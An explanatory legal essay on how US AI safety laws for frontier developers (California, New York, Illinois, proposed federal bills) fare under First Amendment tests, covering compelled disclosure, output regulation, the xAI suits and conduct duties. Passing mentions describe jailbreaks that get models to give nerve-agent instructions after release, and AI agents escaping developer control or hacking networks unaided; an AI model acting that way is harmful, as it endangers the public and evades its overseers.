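# How to draft AI safety laws that survive First Amendment challenge

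## How a speech challenge can stop an AI safety law

AI safety laws are statutes and rules that aim to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially catastrophic harm such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help. Three US states have enacted such laws for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and members of Congress have proposed a national version. These laws regulate much that is information, including what a model can tell its users and what its developer must publish about it. A company that objects can therefore challenge them in court under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. The amendment binds the states and protects companies, and courts apply it to laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. A judge who thinks a law probably violates the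 amendment can block it before the state enforces it.

### What the laws require

The California, New York and Illinois laws share their central definitions almost word for word. Under the California text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developor also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies meet both thresholds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with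 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack (or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it). Risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form do not count.

California went first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 the next year; most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, as Cease, Weaver and colleagues recount in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025). A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, acts on the results, and secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With each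 new model, every frontier developer must publish a short report covering details such as its release date and intended uses, and a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A large developer that breaks its own framework is liable, but the statute doesn't set a minimum for how protective the framework must be, so a company could adopt a weak one and follow it without penalty.

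New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The statutory text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's framework and model-report duties and tightens some other requirements. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and may consider further publication requirements. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy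 or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its coverage, 72-hour deadline and penalty caps match New York's, and its main addition is a yearly audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party, with no financial tie to it, to check its compliance each year (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, then post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1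 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers will operate the same models in all three states.

Congress could displace these state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act and asked for comments before introducing it (Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). The draft combines duties much like the states' with a three-year bar on any state law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that bar to affect SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 most (*Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Developers would face fines of up to $1 million per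 violation per day and would have to hire federally licensed auditors to judge both whether they comply and whether their precautions are adequate. The draft's prospects were poor from the start. On the day of its release, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy declined to support it as it stood (*STATEMENT*, 2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It draws on the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In mid-September Congress still had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A federal statute of this kind would free developers from the state laws it displaced, but they could still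 challenge the statute on speech grounds, because the First Amendment also limits Congress.

### How speech law reaches them

The most direct kind of AI safety law forbids a model to produce certain things, and it is also the easiest to attack as censorship. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a frontier model that users could easily induce to give detailed instructions for a bioweapon. Critics argued that this was an unconstitutional limit on expression. Lawfare's 2024 essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replied that engineers build a frontier model to produce almost anything, including facts they don't know and opinions they would reject, so its outputs are nobody's message. On this view, a model is a tool for expression, and the Constitution protects such tools and the people who read their outputs, but less strongly than it protects a speaker. The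 essay accepts that a law against AI criticism of the government would rightly be struck down. None of the three enacted state laws orders a model to refuse anything, so this dispute mostly doesn't affect them.

AI safety laws are much more vulnerable when they order companies to publish information. A government that makes a company publish information about its products is regulating the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). Akerman expects compelled speech to be the main First Amendment dispute over SB 315, and thinks the state has the stronger argument because developers would be describing their own protocols and past events, not taking an ideological position. That seems right for release dates and incident reports, but less clearly right for a summary of how dangerous a developer judges its own model to be,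 or for an auditor's criticisms that the developer has to post on its own website.

A law can also stop someone from publishing a model or a piece of research. Challengers to such a law rely on the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s, in which a mathematician contested export rules that required a licence before he could publish encryption code. They argue that if code is speech, so are model weights, and that a ban on releasing them is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it occurs. The Lawfare essay answers that people do not write model weights and cannot read them. A restriction on their release would depend on what the weights do, and courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code, which programmers write and read. This answer is weaker for research, because a paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards is ordinary human expression. A rule against publishing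 it would be much harder to defend than a rule about the weights.

### The tests, from hardest to easiest

Once a court finds that a law burdens speech, how strong the government's justification must be depends heavily on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what someone says or dictates what someone must say. A city's ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral, but a ban on only political loudspeakers is content-based. Similarly, a requirement to keep AI model weights on secured servers is content-neutral because it applies whatever the model would output, while a ban on model answers about uranium enrichment is content-based because it depends on the subject. A duty to publish a safety framework is also content-based in this sense, since the statute lists the topics the framework must cover.

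Strict scrutiny is the default for content-based laws. The government must show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", and laws rarely survive this test, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. Judges are unlikely to doubt that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. Narrow tailoring is harder to prove because the state must show that no less restrictive measure would work about as well, so a single plausible alternative can put the law at risk.

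Intermediate scrutiny comes in two versions. For commercial speech, which is speech tied to a commercial transaction, courts use the *Central Hudson* test, which requires that the government's interest be substantial and that the law directly advance it and be no more extensive than necessary. The other version covers content-neutral laws that burden speech as a side effect of regulating something else. The interest must be important or substantial and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must burden speech no more than its purpose requires, though it need not be the least restrictive means. Laws do survive both versions, but the outcome is hard to predict. The Lawfare essay argued that SB 1047 would have passed the second version because it restricted models for their hazardous capabilities and let developers instead certify that their models reasonably excluded those capabilities.

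Zauderer review, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies only to compelled commercial disclosures. The required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and the requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test, but it is uncertain when courts will apply it. Many courts have used it for health and safety warnings, but a minority would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, which few AI safety disclosures do.

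Courts apply rational-basis review, the ordinary test for economic regulation, when a law regulates conduct but not speech. The challenger must show that the law has no rational connection to any legitimate purpose, and the judge may accept a purpose the legislature never mentioned. States almost never lose under this test, which would apply to a rule about locks on data-centre doors.

Some speech falls largely outside this scale. Courts have long allowed governments to punish speech integral to a crime, for example, and have upheld a ban on speech that materially assists foreign terrorist groups. The Lawfare essay would put the capabilities that SB 1047 targeted, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, in one of these categories. That may well be right for a finished set of bioweapon instructions, but it is harder to justify for the large body of ordinary biology that a model would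 have to withhold to keep such instructions out of reach.

### How a case runs

A developer does not have to break the law and wait for a penalty. If it faces a credible threat of enforcement, it can sue the official who would enforce the law, usually the state's attorney general, in federal court. It will normally ask at once for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. Under the standard the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the developer must show that:

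- it is likely to win the case in the end;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours it;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

In speech cases, the first factor, likelihood of success on the merits, largely decides whether a court blocks the law. Courts treat even a short loss of speech rights as irreparable harm, and when the government is the defendant, they treat its hardship and the public interest as one question. If strict or intermediate scrutiny applies, the government must justify the law within weeks or months of the complaint, usually without a trial. If a state plans to gather its evidence later, the law may already be blocked by then.

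Whichever side loses the motion can appeal immediately. The ruling usually stands during the appeal, so the law stays in force or stays blocked until the appeals court decides. xAI lost its motion against AB 2013, California's training-data law, in March 2026 and appealed, and that appeal may produce the first appellate opinion on an AI disclosure law. The timing of a challenge also depends on when the law's duties begin. Akerman thinks courts are unlikely to engage seriously with SB 315 before mid-to-late 2027, because its core requirements start in 2028.

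A lawsuit can also end a law without any ruling. Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024, which required AI developers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued, arguing that the definition forced developers to adopt contested positions on which kinds of discrimination are acceptable, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado repealed the statute before it took effect and enacted a narrower one. The suit was probably not the only cause, since the governor had voiced reservations from the beginning and, as Akerman notes, repeal might have come anyway. The Justice Department's task force on AI litigation has since been looking for more such cases to join, so a state that defends an AI safety law may well face both a developer and the federal government.

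### Why the choice of test often decides the case

California's AB 587 shows how this choice can decide a case. The law required social media companies to report on their content-moderation policies in categories that the state specified, including hate speech and misinformation. A district court applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The two courts reached opposite results on the same statute and facts because they classified the speech differently.

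A developer challenging SB 53 would try to get the same description for its risk assessments. It could cite the Ninth Circuit's decision to also apply strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products pose to children. The court objected that the law required businesses "to opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. California would reply that a catastrophic-risk summary describes a product's hazards and doesn't judge anyone's speech. Both descriptions are plausible, so a drafter should assume that a court could adopt either.

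A loss in court can weaken laws other than the one struck down. A district court's ruling binds no other court, but a published opinion from an appeals court binds every federal trial court in its circuit, and a Supreme Court opinion binds those in every circuit. Later courts apply the opinion's legal rule to other laws, which may be much better drafted. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace one example. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres post certain notices, partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Lower courts have since relied on the "uncontroversial" requirement to strike down mandatory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate, where the controversy was a scientific disagreement about the size of a risk. Experts disagree at least as sharply about catastrophic risk from AI. The three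 state laws' shared wording adds to the legal risk. A Ninth Circuit opinion on SB 53 would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, but lawyers there would be arguing about nearly identical sentences.

Drafters can change a law so that it faces an easier First Amendment test, but those changes can also make it less protective. Duties that concern what a developer does, such as securing its model's weights, are easier to defend than duties that concern what the developer or its model says, but they don't stop a user from getting weapons advice from a model that is working as its developer intended. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments and, where possible, to tie disclosures to the product so that they help customers evaluate it. But a facts-only report can leave out the developer's own estimate of how dangerous the model is, which may be what the public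 most needs to know. Disclosures written for customers are also an awkward fit for models that a company runs only internally, where some of the worst risks could arise before there is any product to sell.

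## Two opposed starting points: regulate dangerous outputs, or rely on existing law

Some people see little point in drafting around the First Amendment and think legislatures don't need to trade protection for legal safety in this way. One camp holds that AI outputs are not protected speech, so a state can ban the dangerous ones directly. The other holds that outputs are protected, so a state should leave them alone and punish fraud, hacking and other harmful acts under laws that apply whatever tool the offender used.

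### Salib's case that outputs are nobody's speech

Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), gives the fullest version of the first view. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety. He starts from the premise that the First Amendment's strongest protection covers communication by someone who has First Amendment rights. He then considers everyone who might be speaking when a chatbot answers a question, and rules each of them out:

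- The AI system has no constitutional rights. Current law gives speech rights only to humans within the legal or territorial reach of the United States, though Salib accepts that this could change.
- The developer did not write the model's weights and cannot predict its answers. If a user asks for the model's favourite number, almost every possible answer is one that the developer's staff would not have given.
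- The user asks a question to get something new, so the answer is no more the user's speech than a friend's answer would be.
- The company that owns the model has speech rights only because the people in it do. If none of those people is speaking, the company has no speech to protect.

Developers do train models to give better answers, often by having people rate responses and adjusting the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Salib compares this to teaching values to an unruly child. A parent's teaching influences what the child says, but the child's words are not the parent's speech.

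Under this theory, outputs would keep some protection because people with rights read them and use them to write. When a law limits what people can hear from a speaker who has no rights, Salib would require only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest. When a law limits a tool that people use to express themselves, he would apply intermediate scrutiny. Salib says most scholars who have written on the question disagree with him and think outputs are somebody's protected speech, although they differ about whose: Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo say the programmer's, and Cass Sunstein says the user's. Their disagreement helps Salib a little, but a court could protect outputs by accepting just one of these views.

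### The statute this would allow

Salib wants to regulate outputs because he thinks nothing else will work as well. Nobody can tell whether a model is safe by reading its weights, so a legislature can't write a rule that requires safe code. It also can't write a rule about training data that guarantees a safe result. It can only let a developer train a model, test its outputs, and attach legal consequences to the results.

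Salib's statute would therefore require evaluation before release. If a model regularly produced highly dangerous outputs, the developer would have to withhold it or even destroy it. If the outputs were only mildly dangerous and rare, the developer might pay for each one. Salib doesn't think payment alone is enough, since no company could cover the damage from a pandemic. Developers would decide how to pass the tests, much as carmakers choose their own engineering to meet emissions standards.

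The test would also have to cover more than catastrophic outputs. Users often find prompts that get around a model's safety training (jailbreaks), so a model that refuses during testing to explain how to make the nerve agent VX may explain it a week after release. Salib would let regulators act on warning signs, such as a model giving instructions for making tear gas or rat poison.

The choice of legal test matters most for this margin of safety. A penalty for explaining rat poison would probably fail strict scrutiny, because it restricts information far less dangerous than the harm the state fears. Under intermediate scrutiny, the frequency of jailbreaks would be a reasonable justification. The Lawfare essay on SB 1047 goes further and argues that a safety rule would be valid even if no developer could yet meet it, just as a state can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even though the ban stops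 protesters from burning effigies. Even on his own theory, though, Salib expects rules about deadly outputs to survive most easily, rules about false or deceptive outputs to need more careful drafting, and rules about bigoted outputs to face the most trouble.

### The case for relying on existing law

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, takes nearly the opposite position. In *AI + 1A* (2026), its lawyer Corbin Barthold argues that two doctrines protect AI outputs. The first is the right to receive information, which applies regardless of who the speaker is. The Supreme Court has held many times that Americans have this right. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), it protected a Jehovah's Witness who took leaflets door to door, partly because householders were entitled to decide for themselves whether to accept them. The most useful case for AI is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965).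 Federal law let the Postal Service hold back a Chinese communist magazine until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down as a limit on the addressee's rights, without needing to find that the publisher in Beijing had any.

Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to rebut the objection that readers have a right only to what is left after the state has regulated the source. In that case, the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. The book was unprotected, but a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book on the shelves will stock fewer books, and the public will lose access to lawful ones. A developer that is liable for every bad answer would presumably restrict lawful answers too.

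The second doctrine is editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state limits on how social media platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own expression. Barthold argues that an AI company makes similar choices when it selects training data, decides what behaviour to aim for and builds guardrails. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately to ask whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it hands the decisions to an AI system. Barthold thinks that requiring a human choice behind each output is legally wrong and unworkable.

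The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, also holds that the First Amendment covers AI, and it stresses how many relevant laws states already have. Statutes on fraud, forgery and defamation apply whether or not someone uses a chatbot. Such laws rarely raise a serious speech problem. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers for breaking a promise of confidentiality, because the rule about promises applied to everyone and burdened the press only incidentally. Relying on existing law also leaves developers no new statute to challenge.

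Barthold claims that there is little room for new rules, not that every one must fail. He mainly criticizes bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from chatbots. Those bans are easier to attack than a rule about nerve agents, where the state's interest is stronger and the lost speech is worth less.

### How each side answers the other

Barthold's best reply to Salib is that if outputs get no protection as speech, a government could decide what chatbots may tell people about its record, and could require them to give its version. Salib answers that listeners keep their rights, but the test he proposes for listeners is very weak. It comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court accepted that they had an interest in hearing him, but found the government's stated reason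 legitimate and declined to examine it further. *Mandel* was an immigration case, and courts defer to the government on immigration for reasons that have little to do with speech. Under the same test, a state could suppress chatbots' discussion of a strike or a protest just by giving a plausible public-order reason. Intermediate scrutiny, which Salib would apply to outputs as tools, protects readers much better, so this half of his theory is more likely to persuade a judge.

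Salib's side has a good reply to the editorial control argument. A company that chooses a model's general behaviour hasn't chosen each answer, and no developer wants to express a recipe for a pathogen. Most already train their models to withhold such recipes, so a law requiring this would interfere little with their editorial judgment. The reply is weaker for opinions and tone, because OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents describing how their models should behave and use them in training. This gives developers a stronger claim to authorship of a model's manner than they had when Salib wrote.

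His stronger reply is that existing law mostly punishes people after the harm, and someone planning a mass-casualty attack may not care about punishment. Existing law also tends not to reach the developer. Federal law already makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends them to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A developer usually knows nothing about the conversation in question, so the statute would reach the attacker but probably not the company whose model helped. The right to receive information also has little relevance when an AI agent breaks into a network by itself, since nobody is reading anything. FIRE and TechFreedom would point out that hacking is already illegal, but hacking laws generally apply only when a person meant to do it.

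### What *Garcia* decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the case most often cited against First Amendment protection for chatbot output, and many summaries overstate it. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots. The company asked the federal district court in Orlando to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" and that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

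Conway left open whether the output was speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the case can go on. She decided that the company hadn't yet justified ending the case on First Amendment grounds, and it could have raised the defence again with more evidence and a better argument. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, which is the route Barthold favours. She let product-liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its characters expressed.

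The case later settled, as Barthold notes, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling binds no other court, but it is still useful to states because it shows that a judge may demand an explanation of why outputs are speech.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota has since tested output-based drafting more directly. Its House File 1606, which only one of the 198 voting legislators opposed, took effect on 1 August 2026. The law concerns fake nude images rather than mass casualties, but it works much like the per-output liability that Salib describes. It forbids a company to let users "access, download, or use" a website, app or other service to "nudify" an image, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation (Kosseff 2026, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*). Victims can also sue.

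Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person depicted. "Intimate part" has the same meaning as in the state's criminal code on sexual conduct and covers the groin, buttocks, breast and inner thigh. The company is liable whether or not it knew about the image or tried to prevent it.

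Elon Musk's AI company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photographs, sued on 27 July, arguing that the law was content-based and overbroad. A law is overbroad when too many of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones, and a company can make this argument even if the state could properly punish some of what its own product does. The legal expert Kathryn Tewson pointed out that a woman may trigger the penalty by uploading a photo of herself in a sundress and asking to see herself in a bikini. According to Gizmodo, xAI also gave the examples of shirtless men and a satirical picture of a governor and a former governor as sumo wrestlers. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which had supported an earlier version of the bill, opposed the final one (Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026)).

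Minnesota had a model to follow, which makes these gaps hard to excuse. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the state's supreme court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a law against sharing private sexual images. Mike Masnick explains in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) that the law survived because it applied only when the offender acted intentionally and the person shown had not consented, covered only private speech, and exempted uses such as journalism. House File 1606 applies regardless of consent or state of mind, even if nobody ever shares the image. It has no exemption for art, medicine or politics, and no safe harbour for a company that works hard to block such images.

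In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office defends the state's law with an argument that resembles Salib's theory. It argues that xAI isn't speaking when a user makes a picture, and that xAI can't assert its users' rights because it bans and even sues users who do what the law forbids. It says the law regulates a feature of a tool, as a law might restrict lock picks, so at most intermediate scrutiny applies. It cites decisions that treated code for decrypting films and for printing guns as functional. It also notes that xAI concedes that protecting people from the images the law targets is important.

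The comparison with decryption code seems weak. A decryption program does one thing, while an image generator makes pictures of almost anything, and whether Grok has broken Minnesota's law depends on what the picture shows. The Supreme Court said in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that a rule can be content-neutral even if an official has to read a sign to apply it. Unlike Minnesota's law, however, the rule in that case depended on whether a sign advertised something located elsewhere. A state that banned chatbot answers about enriching uranium would have the same difficulty as Minnesota.

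### What the Minnesota courts have and haven't ruled

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect, and on 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction. Neither decision approved the law under the First Amendment. In September he reasoned that xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the bill before suing, which "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", given the damage that such images do (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026)). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a website that tracks such cases.

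Courts rarely decide speech cases on these factors, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, requires proof of irreparable harm even in those cases. The state's brief cites *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), in which that court reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely First Amendment violation without examining the harm separately. A developer challenging a law there needs to sue early and bring evidence of harm.

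Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, but the Eighth Circuit suspended it on 2 October (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). The order is weak evidence that the judges took xAI's arguments seriously. Courts normally consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, but the judges may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay. Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind a state must prove to hold an AI company liable.

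xAI told the court that penalties of $500,000 an image and the lack of a safe harbour left it no practical choice but to restrict Grok's editing features. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that the tool had changed by the time of the September ruling. If the restrictions also blocked lawful edits, they affected the public in the way that worried the Court in *Smith*.

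A legislature could fix most of Minnesota's problems with ordinary drafting. It could limit a ban on weapons assistance to answers that add materially to what is already public, exempt legitimate research, and protect developers that test their models and fix the problems they find. Each change would make the law easier to defend. But the first would also remove the margin of safety that Salib considers essential. The narrower ban would not cover instructions for rat poison, which are easy to find and useful to a regulator only as a warning sign.

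### Why most drafters assume some protection

No binding appellate decision supports either position, so a drafter has to consider what happens if each assumption proves wrong. If a legislature assumes that outputs are protected and courts later agree with Salib that they are not, the state's law will be narrower than it could have been, but the legislature can amend it. If the legislature assumes that outputs are unprotected and courts disagree, they may block the law before anyone enforces it, and the opinion may damage other states' laws. The second mistake is usually worse, unless a catastrophe occurs while the narrower law is in force.

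Even under Salib's theory, a drafter can't ignore the First Amendment, because a law must still pass intermediate scrutiny if a court treats outputs as tools for expression. Whichever view of outputs is right, a careful drafter would gather evidence of a real danger and narrow the definitions.

Relying on existing law is safest in court, but it leaves the state with little power to make a developer test or secure a model before anything goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois all wanted more power than that, so they put duties on developers instead of banning outputs. The state's case for those duties depends much less on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

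## Duties on developers: security, testing and safe operation

A law can regulate what a developer does without regulating what its chatbot says. Such a law requires a company to protect its model's weights from theft, test the model before release, keep the ability to shut it down, contain accidents, and not punish employees who report dangers. The argument for this design is that speakers must obey ordinary safety rules like everyone else, just as a newspaper's offices must pass fire inspections. This argument works well for most of these duties but less well for testing, because a developer tests a language model by asking it questions and judging the answers.

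The three state laws make limited use of this design. Apart from protecting whistleblowers, they mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks, which turns rules about conduct into rules about publishing. A plain duty to secure model weights would raise fewer speech problems, but the government would have to decide how much security is enough.

### Which duties touch expression

A duty to protect model weights from theft does not regulate expression, because failing to secure a server communicates nothing. The duty raises a speech problem only when a developer wants to publish its weights. A drafter can avoid this problem by applying the duty only while the developer keeps the weights private, but the law would then not prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

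Testing requirements can regulate speech as well as conduct. Running the tests is conduct, and a company that keeps the results in its own files tells the public nothing. A duty to publish the results is a compelled disclosure and needs a separate defence. The legislature also has to specify what developers must test for, which may be a subject or an opinion. A duty to fix the problems found in testing often requires developers to change the model's output.

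A shutdown duty requires a developer to build a mechanism, such as a way to halt every running copy of a model, and building it expresses nothing. An order to use the mechanism could cut off a service that millions of people read and write with, so it matters what triggers the order. An order issued after a break-in by the model is much easier to defend than one issued after an offensive answer. A strict shutdown duty would also forbid open release in practice, because a developer can't recall published weights. Lawfare's essay accepted that SB 1047 would have restricted some open-source releases for a similar reason.

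Incident response is conduct, except for the report to the state, which is speech. The developer cuts off a hijacked account, isolates the affected servers, preserves the logs and repairs the fault.

Whistleblower protection lets the public hear more speech. It stops an employer from firing or demoting someone for reporting a danger, and courts have long treated such retaliation as conduct rather than speech. If a developer objects that the law overrides its staff's confidentiality agreements, the dispute is mainly about contracts and trade secrets.

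### How courts judge rules about conduct

The intermediate scrutiny that courts apply when a rule about conduct happens to burden speech comes from a draft-card case. In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to win others over to his antiwar beliefs. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) and said that such a rule is valid if:

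- the government has constitutional power to make it;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
- the burden on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

A duty to secure model weights should pass easily. States have broad power over public safety, and theft of a model that can help build weapons is a serious danger. The danger would be the same if the model only designed proteins, and securing a server doesn't stop anyone from speaking. A carelessly drafted testing duty could fail the third part of the test. If the state is worried that a model's answers will persuade people, its interest is in suppressing expression, and the court will normally apply strict scrutiny.

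The Court also noted that draft cards proved a man had registered, helped him and his draft board reach each other, and made forgeries easier to trace. Congress therefore had reasons to protect the cards that had nothing to do with protest. An AI safety law needs practical reasons of the same kind.

Some duties don't even have to pass this test. *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986) concerned an adult bookshop near Buffalo where, in 1982, an undercover deputy sheriff saw customers having sex and men offered him sex for money at least four times. State law let a court close a building for a year if it was used for prostitution. New York's highest court applied *O'Brien* and held that closure went too far because an order against the sexual activity would have been enough. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that *O'Brien* has "no relevance to a statute directed at imposing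 sanctions on nonexpressive activity". He added that the First Amendment wouldn't help a bookseller who knowingly broke the fire code either. In her concurrence, Justice O'Connor gave the arrest of a newscaster for a traffic violation as another example.

*Arcara* would help a state a great deal, because a developer fined for leaving its weights unprotected couldn't defeat the fine by showing that a milder penalty would have worked. Burger's reasoning also suggests that a shutdown power should not depend on the content of a model's output. He distinguished the closure order from a prior restraint partly because the order had nothing to do with which books the shop sold.

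But Burger kept two exceptions. Courts still apply First Amendment scrutiny when the penalty is for expressive conduct, as O'Brien's was, and when a rule about something non-expressive inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. For the second, he cited a Minnesota tax on large purchases of ink and newsprint, which the Court had struck down because newspapers paid almost all of it. A frontier developer would probably argue that a law covering perhaps a dozen companies, all selling systems that write text, singles out speech businesses in the same way. The state can answer that ink is mostly useful for printing, while it regulates these models because they could help someone commit mass murder or could break into a power grid. The state's argument seems stronger, but it isn't certain to win. And if a developer could show that officials were using a security rule to punish a model's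 politics, it could still claim selective prosecution under Burger's opinion.

Rules about data are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenge than rules about security measures. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a Vermont law on pharmacy records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies couldn't sell the records for marketing and drug companies couldn't use them to market their products. Vermont saw this as regulating a commodity, but the Court struck the law down. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case, the Court found "content and speaker-based restrictions" because the law disfavoured marketing and the people who did it. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) noted that the Court also suggested there was a "strong argument" that the records themselves were speech.

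Limits on training data are the developer duty most vulnerable under *Sorrell*. A law that made developers remove papers on pathogen engineering from their training sets would restrict information by subject, and if it exempted universities, it would also discriminate between users. Access controls on weights are safer as long as they treat outsiders alike. A rule that let a developer share its weights with defence contractors but not with journalists would favour some recipients over others, as Vermont's law did in *Sorrell*.

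### When code counts as speech

A developer may also argue that its weights are speech, since courts have sometimes protected software. Those cases involved code that people wanted to read. The mathematician in *Bernstein* had written his encryption program as an academic project and wanted to teach it. A district court and then a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code as a way to exchange ideas about programming, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

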